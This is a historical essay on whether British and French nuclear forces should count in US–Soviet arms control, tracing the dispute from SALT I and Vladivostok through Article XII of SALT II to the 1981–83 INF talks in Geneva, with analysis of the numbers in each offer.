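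Mitterrand (1983), in *Fernsehinterview des französischen Staatspräsidenten am 16. November 1983*, told television viewers that France was not at Geneva and that most of its missiles were at sea. The American and Soviet negotiators there were discussing land-based missiles. Counting the French submarines would have brought 80 French missiles into talks that left out hundreds of American and Soviet submarine missiles.

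This argument excludes most of the 162 missiles in the Soviet count, but not the 18 French S-3s, which were land-based and of intermediate range. To exclude those, France had to argue that its forces were independent and that it was not a party to the talks. That would leave only 18 French warheads at issue, compared with more than 1,000 on the Soviet SS-20s.

Like Britain, France said it might negotiate one day. Foreign minister Claude Cheysson said in February 1983 that France would join talks only after the two main nuclear powers had reduced the "gigantic" dimensions of their arsenals. He also said France could not let its security depend on others, even allies, according to The Press (1983), a New Zealand newspaper.

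Mitterrand presented France's conditions to the United Nations General Assembly on 28 September 1983. The superpowers would have to limit their defensive systems and cut their arsenals until the gap between those arsenals and France's had changed in nature. He also required progress on the imbalance of conventional forces in Europe and on eliminating chemical and biological weapons. Schroeder, who lists these conditions, found them more or less unchanged in 1987 and thought it optimistic to expect anyone to meet them soon.

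France's stated conditions, unlike Britain's, included conventional forces, because the French government saw its nuclear weapons as an answer to Soviet superiority in conventional arms as well as to Soviet missiles. If both sides cut only their nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would keep that superiority and France would have fewer weapons to deter a conventional attack.

Robbin Laird, an American analyst whom Schroeder cites, suggested that France also refused because letting others count its forces in arms control would make it acknowledge a nuclear role beyond the defence of its own vital interests. French leaders had hinted at such a role without committing to it. In 1977 the prime minister, Raymond Barre, said that the deterrent could apply to neighbouring and allied territory. His successor Pierre Mauroy said in 1981 that France could not concern itself only with attacks on its own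 soil. In a negotiation between alliances, France might have had to say whether its deterrent covered its neighbours and allies.

### What Britain's American missiles proved

Moscow could more easily describe the British force than the French one as an extension of American power. Britain bought its missiles from the United States and assigned its submarines to NATO. According to Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of nuclear strategy whom Schroeder cites, a planning staff at the American Strategic Air Command allocated the British targets. France built its own missiles and submarines, although it bought American tanker aircraft for its bombers.

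British governments further weakened the case by the way they defended their nuclear force. They did not want to seem to doubt the American guarantee, so they borrowed a French idea and called their deterrent a second centre of decision within the alliance. A Soviet leader who thought the American president would hold back would still have to worry about the British prime minister. American officials also said the force made their own country safer. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, wrote in 1981 that Britain's choice of Trident enhanced the security of both countries. Moscow could reasonably ask why weapons that made America safer should not be counted on the American side.

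However, a second centre of decision is useful only if it can decide differently from the first. Britain kept a separate set of targets for use on its own. Winston Churchill had explained why in 1955, when he told Parliament that if Britain depended on another country's weapons, targets that were "a matter of life and death" to Britain might not come first. Freedman could hardly find a senior British politician out of office who assumed the force had any purpose except as a last resort for Britain.

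American officials once complained that the allied forces were too independent. Robert McNamara, defence secretary in the early 1960s, called national nuclear forces dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence and lacking in credibility. He wanted to keep any nuclear war limited by sparing Soviet cities at first, and feared that allies would make this impossible by firing at cities on their own. He would not have worried about British submarines if he had been sure of controlling them, but Washington still sold Britain the missiles for them.

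The evidence therefore supports the Soviet view of who supplied the British force, but not of who would decide to fire it. Moscow could still argue that supply mattered more for a treaty, because a treaty lasts for years and Washington had a large say in what Britain would own in the 1990s. But relying on American supply also made counting more dangerous for Britain. If British missiles came out of the American total, the United States would have had to cut its own force to make room for any additional missiles it sold to Britain. France, which built its own missiles, could have ignored American objections more easily.

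Britain also relied on Washington to keep its force out of the negotiations, which Barton calls Britain's most vital interest in the INF talks. In return, it publicly supported the zero option, Reagan's offer to cancel the new American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its own. Privately, British officials hoped the deal would never happen, because they thought NATO needed the American missiles whether or not the SS-20s existed.

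In April 1982 Sir Curtis Keeble, the ambassador in Moscow, suggested that British and Soviet experts compare their figures on the nuclear balance. London refused, partly because it feared being drawn into the negotiations. That October the defence secretary, John Nott, worried that the public saw the government as "the creature of the Americans". Moscow took much the same view, and London's refusal to hold even a technical discussion is unlikely to have changed that.

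### Western critics of the refusal

On 28 September 1983, the day before Thatcher's meeting with Reagan, Vice President George Bush told reporters that the British and French forces would have to be addressed "somewhere along the line". Associated Press reported him as saying that arms control negotiations must include them. The British embassy complained at once. *British and French Nuclear Forces* (Renwick, 1983), a telegram from Washington to the Foreign Office, relayed the explanation from Donald Gregg, Bush's national security adviser. Gregg said Bush had ruled out including the forces in the INF talks, and had added that the United States could not negotiate for its allies and did not intend to dictate to them. Gregg thought this fully compatible with Britain's own offer to review its position after large superpower cuts.

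Soviet writers, including Sobakin, nevertheless cited Bush as Western support for their case. According to the Washington Post, Bush could not say how the problem should be handled or in which negotiation. His remark conceded no more than Thatcher's letter had the day before, but because it came from the American side, it suggested that Washington might one day negotiate over the forces without asking Britain and France. Embassy officials reminded Gregg that the Reagan administration had itself worried that Thatcher's reply to Andropov might give the impression that British or French forces could be counted or compensated for.

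Disagreement within Britain went much further. Labour's manifesto for the June 1983 election proposed including Polaris in disarmament negotiations, and Schroeder describes Labour and the Liberals as favouring unilateral disarmament. A party prepared to give up Polaris anyway would lose nothing by having it counted and might get some Soviet reductions for it. The Conservatives could not make that trade because they intended to keep a nuclear force indefinitely. Newspapers also took up the inconsistency. *"Holes" in Western missile argument* (Getler, 1983), published in the Guardian in August 1983, covered the dispute over leaving out the British and French forces.

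In West Germany, many Social Democrats besides Brandt agreed with Moscow that the forces should count. Sobakin also claimed support from the Dutch and Danish parliaments, but Schroeder notes that he gave no evidence.

The planned modernisation gave a stronger argument to American analysts who favoured bringing British and French forces into arms control in the mid-1980s. Thatcher could call 64 Polaris missiles insignificant, but British and French plans for the 1990s would multiply the number of warheads. The British government replied that it would not load Trident to full capacity and would deploy only the minimum number of warheads needed to hold key aspects of Soviet power at risk. Even that limited number was four times the old one, so the reply did not disprove the critics' point. Time's *Diplomacy* asked in 1983 whether Andropov had offered to count warheads in order to prevent the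 modernisation, which would mean that Moscow and the critics had the same worry.

Some Americans feared that an ally's early use of nuclear weapons could drag the United States into a nuclear war. Senator Sam Nunn wrote in 1974 that if France used its short-range nuclear weapons during a conventional battle in central Europe, it could force the United States to follow. Jacques Andréani, then director of political affairs at the French foreign ministry, replied in 1983 that a country risking its very existence would not cross the nuclear threshold lightly. He also argued that the extra risk would make an aggressor's calculations harder and so protect the alliance. Counting French missiles in a treaty would not have addressed Nunn's concern, because the French president would still have decided whether to fire them.

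Others thought that consulting the allies and including them in negotiations would strengthen NATO. Supporters of the British and French forces answered that these forces already strengthened it by sparing the United States the political burden of being the alliance's only nuclear power. It would also have been hard to get Britain and France to take part. In *Strategic nuclear forces of Britain and France*, Prados, Wit and Zagurek (1986) thought the two countries were unlikely to negotiate over their forces unless the superpowers severely restricted their own strategic programmes, above all missile defences.

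They singled out missile defence because both Soviet and American systems threatened the allies. Soviet defences might have only a marginal effect in the near term, but a future system could make the British and French missiles useless. An American shield could separate the defence of the United States from that of Europe, and Britain and France would then want their own forces even more.

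## Could limits be agreed with the question open? SALT, 1969–1979

The dispute over British and French forces did not prevent agreement in the 1970s, though it affected what each side asked for and how each later described the bargain. Early in SALT I, Gerard Smith told the Soviet delegation that allied forces were outside the scope of the talks and that the United States would not harm its allies' interests to get an agreement. Moscow never accepted this position, but the two governments still signed a freeze on missile launchers in 1972, settled the outline of a longer-term treaty in 1974 and signed that treaty in 1979.

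### Semenov's nine submarines

In April 1972 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, travelled to Moscow, where Brezhnev gave him a paper proposing a freeze on submarine missiles. On 17 May, nine days before the signing, Semenov put much the same terms on record in a unilateral statement. FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the agreement, includes the full text. Semenov said the Soviet Union agreed to the United States and its NATO allies having up to 50 modern missile submarines, with up to 800 launchers. The American share was 41 submarines and 656 launchers, which left the allies with the following:

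50 − 41 = 9 submarines

800 − 656 = 144 launchers

Semenov did not name Britain or France, but no other American ally had such submarines. Nine submarines with 16 missiles each would carry exactly 144. Britain already had its four submarines, but France had only just commissioned its first, so Moscow was allowing for a fleet France had not yet finished. By 1983, the two countries had reached the totals of nine submarines and 144 missiles.

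Semenov added that if the allies came to have more submarines than they had in service or under construction on the day of signature, the Soviet Union would have the right to "a corresponding increase". This was a claim to one-for-one compensation, but only for future growth. Moscow had not acted on it when the agreement expired in 1977.

Semenov's total of 50 submarines did not fit the agreement. A protocol allowed the United States up to 44 submarines and 710 launchers if it scrapped 54 older land-based launchers. With nine allied submarines, the West would have had 53 submarines and 854 launchers, more than he had said Moscow agreed to. Either the Soviet government expected Washington not to use its full allowance, or it cared more about recording the claim than about the exact figure.

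Smith replied on 24 May that the United States "does not accept the validity of the considerations" in Semenov's statement. On 26 May, Semenov read the statement again and Smith repeated his rejection. Later that day, Nixon and Brezhnev signed an agreement that did not mention British or French forces.

### Were the unequal ceilings silent compensation?

The Soviet Union nevertheless got higher ceilings. Eric Grove, a British naval historian whom Schroeder cites, argued in 1986 that Washington had allowed this partly to meet Soviet concerns about British and French submarines, though it did not admit this motive. The numbers give his theory only limited support.

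| | Submarines | Launchers on submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet ceiling | 62 | 950 |
| American ceiling | 44 | 710 |
| Difference between the ceilings | 18 | 240 |
| Allied forces implied by Semenov's figures | 9 | 144 |

The allied submarines would account for half the difference in submarines and 60 per cent of the difference in launchers. Even by Semenov's count, the Soviet Union could have 12 more submarines and 150 more launchers than the United States and its allies together.

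The Soviet Union also had to give up older launchers to reach its higher ceiling. It started from 740 submarine launchers, and Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement*, which contains an official American account of the terms, explains that it had to destroy one older launcher for each one it added. Reaching 950 would therefore have meant destroying 210 older launchers, leaving its total on land and at sea unchanged at 2,358, against 1,710 for the United States. Most of that gap of 648 was in land-based missiles, where the Soviet Union led by 564, and allied submarines do not obviously explain that lead.

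The best evidence for Grove's view is the order of events. Brezhnev's April paper contained the main elements of Semenov's statement, and Washington later accepted unequal ceilings while rejecting the Soviet reasons for them. But the Americans had their own reasons for accepting them. According to Smith's memoirs, as Schroeder reports them, they thought Moscow would not agree to a freeze on equal terms. The next American submarine missile would not be ready until after the agreement expired, so a five-year freeze would hold back Soviet construction without delaying any American submarine.

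American officials also expected the inequality to cause trouble at home. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), written to help them defend the agreements, predicted that critics would complain of Soviet superiority and say that Washington had nothing left to bargain with except its forward-based systems and "allied capabilities". Officials would probably not have prepared for the second complaint if the administration had already traded those systems and capabilities for the freeze.

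Brezhnev gave another explanation on 25 October 1974. According to an American record filed with Scowcroft (1974), a White House memorandum, he told Kissinger that the United States had deliberately allowed Moscow an "apparent outward advantage" of 62 submarines to 41. He said the United States could accept this because it already had MIRVs and the Soviet Union did not. This counts against Grove, but Brezhnev also had a motive for saying it. He was asking that month for extra launchers because of the allied submarines, and he could hardly do so if he admitted that the 1972 ceilings had already compensated him for them.

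In his statement, Semenov also described the submarine ceilings as only partial compensation for an imbalance in how the two superpowers deployed their submarines, and he wanted the United States to give up its submarine bases abroad. American submarines used Rota in Spain and Holy Loch in Scotland, which, as Zubenko points out, were closer to the Soviet Union than Soviet submarines were to the United States. The higher ceilings probably helped the Soviet leadership with several grievances. There is little sign that American officials meant them as compensation for British and French forces.

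### The Jackson amendment

Congress made the unequal limits hard to repeat, whatever Washington had intended by them. When it approved the agreement in September 1972, it adopted an amendment by Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who thought the terms favoured Moscow. In the amendment, Congress asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental strategic forces than the Soviet Union.

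This wording made it harder to compensate Moscow for allied forces in two ways. It opposed any gap in Moscow's favour, whether from a higher Soviet ceiling or a lower American one. It also compared only the two superpowers' intercontinental forces, so a president could not easily argue that British submarines made up for a lower American total.

The amendment was a request and did not legally bind the president. But a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, and a majority had just backed equal numbers. An administration that wanted to compensate Moscow for the allied forces would now have to do so outside the main ceiling, for example by accepting a Soviet advantage in one kind of weapon.

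### The 200 extra launchers

By October 1974 the two sides were fairly close on a successor agreement. Kissinger, now secretary of state as well as national security adviser, described their positions in a briefing paper for President Ford. Sonnenfeldt had sent Kissinger the paper for approval with *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State*. Washington had proposed that each side come down to 2,200 missile launchers and bombers by 1983. Brezhnev wanted 2,400 each by 1985. Until then, he wanted 2,400 for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, because of its allies' submarines.

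Kissinger saw some basis for the complaint. In another memorandum to Ford, which Zubenko quotes, he wrote that Moscow could hardly ignore British and French submarine missiles, which were "clearly no threat to us but a threat to them". He added that Brezhnev seemed to care mainly about the British ones and might overlook the French. That makes the figure of 200 hard to justify, since Britain had 64 such missiles and even the full allowance in Semenov's statement was 144.

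According to Kissinger's paper, the lower American limit of 2,200 would have had virtually no effect on American programmes in the near term. It left room for 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 496 Poseidons, 240 Tridents and 240 new B-1 bombers. These total 1,976, so the United States could also have kept 224 older bombers and submarine missiles. Kissinger objected mainly to several years of apparent inequality and to "acknowledging the principle of counting Allied forces". Once Washington had conceded this principle, Moscow could have used it again in a later treaty with lower ceilings, or when Britain and France acquired more missiles.

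He suggested a compromise in which the totals would become equal in 1984, a year earlier than Brezhnev proposed. Until then the Soviet Union could have its 200 extra launchers, but it could put MIRVs on only 1,120 missiles, while the United States could put them on 1,320. Each side would lead by 200 in one category. Brezhnev could have told his colleagues that he had won an allowance for the British submarines, and Ford could have told the Senate that the United States had more than made up for it in warheads. Kissinger evidently thought that even after the Jackson amendment a temporary inequality might be acceptable if the United States got something in return.

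### Vladivostok

Ford and Brezhnev did not need this exchange when they met near Vladivostok on 23 November 1974. According to the American transcripts in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vladivostok Summit* (1974), Brezhnev complained on the train from the airport about American talk of stationing two brigades with nuclear weapons in West Germany. But when the formal discussion began that evening, he said that he and Kissinger had argued over forward-based systems and had "finally agreed to leave that issue aside".

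Ford insisted on the last 200 launchers. He said that an agreement had to rest on equivalence and that anything else would be politically impossible in the United States. He wanted a total of 2,400 for each side to win the support of Congress. Gromyko objected that the American position had stiffened since October, which was true, because Ford was now asking for the whole difference at once. By the end of the summit, Brezhnev had accepted equal totals of 2,400, with up to 1,320 MIRVed missiles on each side.

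Moscow's written version of the deal, delivered to the White House on 29 November, did not mention Britain, France or forward-based systems. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* notes a change of wording that confirmed the retreat. Earlier Soviet drafts had referred to "strategic bombers", which on the Soviet definition could include American aircraft in Europe. The new text referred to "heavy bombers", which left most of those aircraft out. Moscow gave up the extra launchers it had demanded in the name of "equality and equal security of both sides", but it kept that favourite phrase as the basis of the new agreement, and the phrase survived into the preamble of the 1979 treaty.

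The high ceilings made this easier for Brezhnev. According to a National Security Council briefing held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the Soviet Union would need only a small reduction to reach 2,400. It could also keep its largest missiles and fit MIRVs to more than half of its permitted launchers. Kissinger had told Brezhnev in October that Moscow would be able to multiply its warheads after 1981 or 1982 because Soviet missiles could lift so much weight. Twenty-nine of the SS-18s it later deployed carried as many warheads as the highest estimate for all British and French missiles in 1983. With so much room under the limit, the Soviet Union could meet the allied threat without a special allowance.

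Zubenko gives a further reason for the retreat. Soviet planners had less cause to worry about the allies when forces were measured by throw-weight, the load that missiles can carry. By this measure, the Soviet force was well ahead of the American, British and French forces combined. In the mid-1970s, the British and French submarine missiles together had a throw-weight of less than 400,000 pounds.

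### What each side said it had received

Schroeder describes the Vladivostok agreement as a package of concessions from both sides. Moscow accepted equal totals and dropped its demands over forward-based and allied forces. Washington stopped asking for cuts in the heaviest Soviet missiles and agreed that bombers, in which it had a large lead, would come under the ceiling. The two governments could agree on these terms and still disagree about which concession had been traded for which.

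At a press conference on 24 November, Kissinger said, "There is no compensation for forward-based systems and no other compensations." But according to the American journalist Strobe Talbott, whom Schroeder cites, Soviet officials claimed that Washington had let the Soviet Union keep its superiority in heavy missiles as compensation for the British, French and forward-based forces.

Kissinger's denial was accurate about the agreed terms. The main ceilings were equal, and nothing in the Soviet record of the deal tied heavy missiles to Britain or France. If the heavy missiles were compensation for the allies' forces, they also far exceeded what they were meant to offset, since the SS-18s eventually carried more than ten times as many warheads as the British and French missiles of 1983. More likely, Washington had failed to get rid of the heavy missiles and Soviet officials later presented that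 failure as a concession. Brezhnev had already rejected a US offer to ban long-range missiles on modern bombers in exchange for a ban on fitting heavy missiles with MIRVs.

There is better evidence of an unspoken trade over the Backfire bomber. According to testimony at a 1979 Senate hearing, quoted by Zubenko, Kissinger barely raised the bomber at Vladivostok because the United States had its superiority in forward-based systems, "plus the substantial forces of the United Kingdom and France". On this account, an American negotiator went easier on a Soviet weapon partly because of allied forces. This fell well short of the compensation Moscow had asked for, because Kissinger had conceded no right to a larger Soviet total and could change his mind.

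He or his successors did change their minds, and the Backfire and the American long-range cruise missile became the two main obstacles to finishing the treaty. Zubenko reports that in 1976 Moscow withdrew an offer on bombers because Washington would not give way on cruise missiles, and then brought up forward-based systems and the British and French arsenals again. This suggests that the Soviet government used the allied forces at least partly for leverage, setting the issue aside when it liked the rest of the deal and raising it again when it did not. But the concern could also have been real, since a government might well reopen an old grievance when the deal that had persuaded it to drop the matter seemed likely to fail.

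West Germany had particular reason to dislike such an informal trade, because the Backfire could easily reach it and neither Britain nor France had promised to protect it with their missiles. The bomber stayed outside the treaty's limits in return for Soviet assurances, and according to Zubenko, the Europeans were dissatisfied.

In 1977 President Carter proposed replacing the Vladivostok numbers with much lower ones, but Brezhnev refused. The treaty they signed two years later kept the Vladivostok limit of 2,400 until 1981, when it was to fall to 2,250. Even the lower limit was above the 2,200 that Washington had proposed in 1974.

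### A promise not to circumvent

Moscow was more successful in addressing its fear that Washington would escape the limits by arming its allies. The 1975 draft banned both transfers and circumvention, but the final treaty kept only the ban on circumvention. In Article XII, printed by The American Presidency Project, each side promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner".

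The difference mattered most to Britain. Under a ban on transfers, selling an ally a missile limited by the treaty would have been a violation whatever the purpose of the sale. Under Article XII, Moscow would have had to argue that the sale circumvented the American limit, and Washington could have answered that it had been selling Britain missiles since long before SALT. The two sides could take such a dispute to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint compliance body, but the commission could not impose a settlement.

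Washington had accepted a stricter rule for defensive weapons. Under the 1972 treaty on missile defences, neither side could give other states such systems or blueprints drawn up specifically for building them. This did the alliance little harm, because no ally was then counting on buying American missile defences, and Britain and France benefited from limits on Soviet ones. The American delegation said at the time that the rule set no precedent for offensive weapons.

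On 29 June 1979, eleven days after the signing in Vienna, the United States told its NATO allies that Article XII only made explicit a duty that any party to a treaty already had. It said the clause would not disturb existing cooperation or prevent the United States from helping them modernise their forces, and that Washington would decide on future transfers case by case. Britain chose the Trident C4 missile in 1980 and changed its order to the larger Trident II in 1982. The Senate never approved the treaty, so these purchases did not test how Article XII would have worked had the treaty been in force, but they fit the American reading of it.

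Even without a ban, the talks made American help less certain. When Britain sought assistance in the early 1970s with the warhead project that became Chevaline, American officials recognised that the Soviets could call it circumvention, especially because the new warhead was meant to defeat Moscow's defences. Zubenko reports that Washington became more cautious about technical assistance while the negotiations continued. Britain and France responded by exploring cooperation, and in 1973 they seriously considered building a missile together. They dropped the idea because of cost, existing commitments and Britain's ties to the United States. Soviet pressure to restrict American help had briefly encouraged a European nuclear partnership that Washington would have found much harder to restrain.

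### Who would join the next round

When Brezhnev and Carter met in Vienna in June 1979 to sign the treaty, Brezhnev asked for more than he had in 1972 or 1974. Instead of extra Soviet launchers, he now wanted Britain and France to take part in the next negotiations on strategic weapons. That would have given both countries a veto over talks between the superpowers. The demand was also hard to reconcile with Article XIV of the treaty, in which the two sides promised to begin new negotiations promptly and set no condition about who else would attend.

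Carter's joking offer to answer for Britain and France if Gromyko would answer for China exposed a difficulty for Moscow. A rule that every nuclear power must take part would have required Moscow to bring in China, a hostile neighbour over which it had no influence. Carter could at least ask his allies, though he had no reason to think they would agree. Soviet officials had worried about China since the talks began in Helsinki in 1969, when they seemed more concerned about it than about Britain or France and wanted the superpowers to agree on a response to "provocative attacks" by third countries. Before Vladivostok, Kissinger had warned Ford to expect private hints from Brezhnev of a joint arrangement aimed at China.

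The next round of talks never opened in that form. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the SALT II treaty. France intended to stay out of any new talks, partly because, in Zubenko's account, it valued its growing technical cooperation with the United States. Later in 1980, Soviet officials indicated that strategic negotiations could begin without including British and French forces after all.

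## Did the demand block a missile agreement? The Geneva talks of 1981–1983

The talks on intermediate-range missiles opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981 and collapsed two years later. In the 1970s Moscow had dropped its claims about British and French forces when it liked the rest of a deal, but in Geneva it included an allowance for them in almost every offer. The same offers would have left the United States with no intermediate-range missiles in Europe, which Washington would probably have refused even if Britain and France had owned no nuclear weapons.

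Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, led the American delegation. Yuli Kvitsinsky, a diplomat who specialised in West German politics, led the Soviet one. The Soviet missile force grew during the talks. NATO (1981) counted 252 SS-20 launchers with 756 warheads in August 1981, and Nitze put the number of launchers at 360 when the talks ended. About two-thirds of them faced Europe. The United States would have no comparable missiles there until the end of 1983, so it was offering to give up weapons it had not yet deployed.

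### Zero or 300

Reagan announced the American opening position, the zero option, on 18 November 1981. (Schroeder's thesis gives the year as 1983, which would be five days before the talks broke down.) The United States would cancel all 572 of its planned missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. The idea came from Europe, and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, then widened it to include the SS-20s facing Asia, according to Time.

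Few people in Washington expected Moscow to accept the zero option. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, recounts in its chapter *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984* that Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, told Reagan and his advisers in October that the Soviets would certainly reject it. He thought the Americans "would be shown as the White Hats" whatever the Soviets answered. Nitze had little faith in zero as an outcome but considered it a good place to start. From Moscow's point of view, it meant destroying hundreds of existing missiles while Britain and France kept all 162 of theirs.

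Brezhnev first suggested that both sides stop deploying new medium-range missiles in Europe until they had a treaty. This would have frozen the SS-20s in place and kept the American missiles out. The Soviet delegation then proposed a ceiling on missiles and aircraft with a range of at least 1,000 kilometres. Each side would come down from about 1,000 of these systems to 600 by 1985 and 300 by 1990. One side was the Soviet Union and the other was NATO, including France, so the 255 British and French missiles and bombers in the Soviet count came out of the Western total:

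300 − 255 = 45

The United States could therefore have had 45 missiles and aircraft in Europe. By the Soviet count, it already had 723 nuclear-capable planes there, so it would have had to remove more than nine in ten of them even if it deployed no new missiles. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) objects that this would also have badly weakened NATO's conventional defence, because the same aircraft could carry ordinary bombs. Small differences in counting British and French systems also changed how many the United States could keep. Christopher Jones, a research associate at the Russian Research Center, listed 263 such systems in The Harvard Crimson's *Soviets and Germans* in May 1983, which would have left the United States with 37.

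Moscow also offered to rid Europe of all medium-range and tactical nuclear weapons. Taken literally, the offer required Britain and France to disarm. It would also have removed the short-range American weapons that NATO relied on against larger Soviet conventional forces. SS-20s in Asia could still have reached much of NATO's territory. Andropov complained in December 1982 that the proposal had met "a solid wall of silence".

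### The walk in the woods

In the summer of 1982 Nitze tried to settle the matter privately. He worried that the governments due to receive the American missiles would lose their nerve before the deployment date, and he did not think Moscow would move much unless Washington did. In July he went for a walk with Kvitsinsky outside Geneva and showed him papers describing a possible compromise, which nobody in Washington had approved.

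Under the package they worked out, each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. The Soviet launchers would carry SS-20s and the American ones cruise missiles:

75 × 3 = 225 Soviet warheads

75 × 4 = 300 American warheads

The United States would give up the Pershing II. It would be allowed more warheads than the Soviet Union because cruise missiles were slow and Soviet air defences could shoot them down. The Soviet Union would freeze its SS-20s in Asia at about 90 launchers, though Nitze had wanted 75 there too.

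The package contained no allowance for Britain and France. Schroeder suggests that Soviet leaders could have told themselves that a monopoly in land-based ballistic missiles made up for the British and French forces, although none of the three Western governments would have accepted this. According to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, Nitze presumed in one of his papers that the United States would consider including those forces or compensating for them. That would have broken with NATO's agreed position, but the package's numbers did not reflect it. The Soviet Union would have had 225 warheads on its missiles in Europe and faced 300 on American missiles, plus the 226 to 290 on British and French ones.

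The American and Soviet governments both rejected the deal. Richard Boverie, an arms control official on the National Security Council staff, wrote that Nitze had "gone far beyond his instructions" and might have undercut the zero option. The White House told George Shultz, the new secretary of state, to turn down what it called "the Soviet proposal".

It is not clear whether Moscow or Washington rejected the plan first. In Schroeder's account, the Soviet answer came in September, after Washington had decided against the plan. An American negotiator in the strategic talks recalled in the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that Moscow rejected it first. He was relieved, because he thought the United States would never have got a satisfactory agreement without the Pershing IIs. If Moscow refused first, it turned down a deal that might still have been available, but if it refused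 second, it may only have been responding to Washington's refusal. When the story reached the press in January 1983, the Soviets presented the plan as an American offer that Washington had withdrawn.

### Why 162 did not equal 162

Andropov made his first major offer on 21 December 1982. He proposed that the Soviet Union keep only as many medium-range missiles in Europe as Britain and France had, and cut further if those countries reduced theirs. In return, the United States would cancel its deployment. Andropov called this "a really honest 'zero' option" between the superpowers, according to the Marxists Internet Archive text.

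It differed less from the earlier Soviet ceiling than it seemed to. In the interview that Troyanovsky circulated the following April, Andropov said each side would keep 162 missiles and 138 aircraft, which again makes 300. British and French missiles would use up the whole of NATO's missile limit, and their 93 bombers would use up most of its aircraft limit:

162 − 162 = 0 American missiles

138 − 93 = 45 American aircraft

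The United States would therefore have kept the same 45 systems as before, but they would all have had to be aircraft.

Moscow would have had to give up all its older missiles and some of its SS-20s. Time magazine counted 243 SS-20s facing Western Europe in May 1983, so a limit of 162 would have meant removing 81. The remaining 162, with three separately aimed warheads each, could have attacked 486 targets, three times as many as the British and French missiles could.

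Britain kept one or two missile submarines on patrol and France kept three, and France had another 18 missiles in silos. Together they could have fired only 82 to 98 of their missiles at short notice. An SS-20 vehicle could fire one missile and then load another, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency complained that the Soviet proposals did not limit the spare missiles.

Andropov was asking for equal forces, and he had chosen to count them in the unit that most favoured his own side. The SS-20s also threatened West Germany and other countries that British and French missiles were not committed to protecting. A Soviet planner could have argued instead that an offset should reflect the damage the Soviet Union might suffer, and that 162 targets were still a great many.

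Time's *Andropov formalizes an offer, but the U.S. and its allies say no* reported that London, Paris and Washington all rejected the offer. Francis Pym, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament the day after the speech that the talks were about parity between the United States and the Soviet Union (Hansard, 1982). Lothar Rühl, a senior official in the West German defence ministry whom Schroeder cites, described the offer as a zero option between the Soviet Union and the two European powers. The Soviet force would fall to zero only if Britain and France gave up all their nuclear weapons.

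### Counting warheads instead

On 30 March 1983, Reagan stopped insisting on zero, though he kept it as a long-term goal. He proposed an interim agreement giving the superpowers equal numbers of warheads on medium-range missiles worldwide. The Americans were ready to discuss any number below 572 and left it to Moscow to name one. When the Soviet delegation would not, the Americans suggested levels between 50 and 450. Moscow rejected the proposal because any number above zero meant American missiles in Europe.

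On 3 May Andropov answered the main objection to his December offer by agreeing to count warheads as well as missiles. The Soviet Union would have no more warheads on its missiles in Europe than Britain and France had on theirs. Schroeder calculates that it would have kept 145 missiles, 17 fewer than under the December offer. With three warheads each, those missiles would have carried 435 warheads.

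That figure depended on the inflated Soviet estimate of British and French warheads. The Western figures of 226 to 290 warheads would have allowed Moscow only 75 to 96 SS-20s, at least 49 fewer. The lower limit, 75, is also the number of SS-20s that the walk in the woods would have left in Europe. If Moscow had accepted an accurate count, its own rule could have produced much the same Soviet force as Nitze's package, but with no American missiles opposite it.

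Counting warheads would also have let the Soviet force grow as Britain and France modernised theirs:

| British and French forces | Missiles | SS-20s allowed if missiles match | Warheads | SS-20s allowed if warheads match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 162 | 162 | 226–290 | 75–96 |
| As planned for the 1990s | 194 | 194 | 1,122 | 374 |

In 1983 the warhead rule was stricter than the missile rule. By the late 1990s it would have allowed 374 SS-20s in Europe, more than the Soviet Union had worldwide when the talks ended. Even the missile rule would have allowed 32 more than in 1983. Under both rules, the American limit would have stayed at zero. Britain's decision to buy Trident would therefore have entitled Moscow to aim more missiles at West Germany, which had no say in the purchase.

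Jones thought this was the purpose of the demand. He pointed out that the Soviets had not objected to the British and French programmes but had only claimed the right to match them, although by his figures those programmes would add nearly 1,000 warheads, far more than the 572 the Americans planned. But in June the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, told the government to propose a nuclear freeze by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. A freeze would have stopped the allied programmes as well as the American deployment, so Moscow did care about the growth of British and French forces.

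Western governments had mixed reactions to the May offer. Pym called it "a step in the right direction", though a very modest one, and Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, welcomed it as a sign that an agreement might be possible that year. Mitterrand said, "This Soviet demand is very old. I will remain deaf." Perle objected that all the Soviet proposals would leave the United States with no nuclear forces in Europe. He was right about missiles, but he exaggerated, because the proposals allowed a few dozen aircraft.

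### The last offers

The Soviet Union had always said it would move its surplus SS-20s east of the Ural mountains. This did little to reassure Western Europe, because the missiles could come back, and it worried Japan. At the end of August 1983, Andropov offered to destroy them instead. But the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found that Moscow meant to destroy only one missile for each surplus launcher, which left it free to keep the spare missiles and to go on building SS-20s in Asia.

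Washington adjusted its position in September. It kept the principle of equal worldwide totals but said it would not station its full entitlement of missiles in Europe, and it offered to reduce the number of Pershing IIs and discuss limits on aircraft. The British Foreign Office telegram *INF* (1983) reports that the allies broadly endorsed these changes at a meeting in Brussels on 19 September, although Greece stayed silent. The Soviet delegation rejected the new proposals.

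On 26 October Andropov lowered his figure again, to about 140 SS-20s with 420 warheads in Europe. He offered to freeze the number in Asia and showed some flexibility about aircraft. American officials were interested in both points, but Andropov would still reduce to 140 only if there were no American missiles in Europe. A British minister told Parliament on 1 November that the Russians were "still insisting on retaining a monopoly" (Hansard, 1983).

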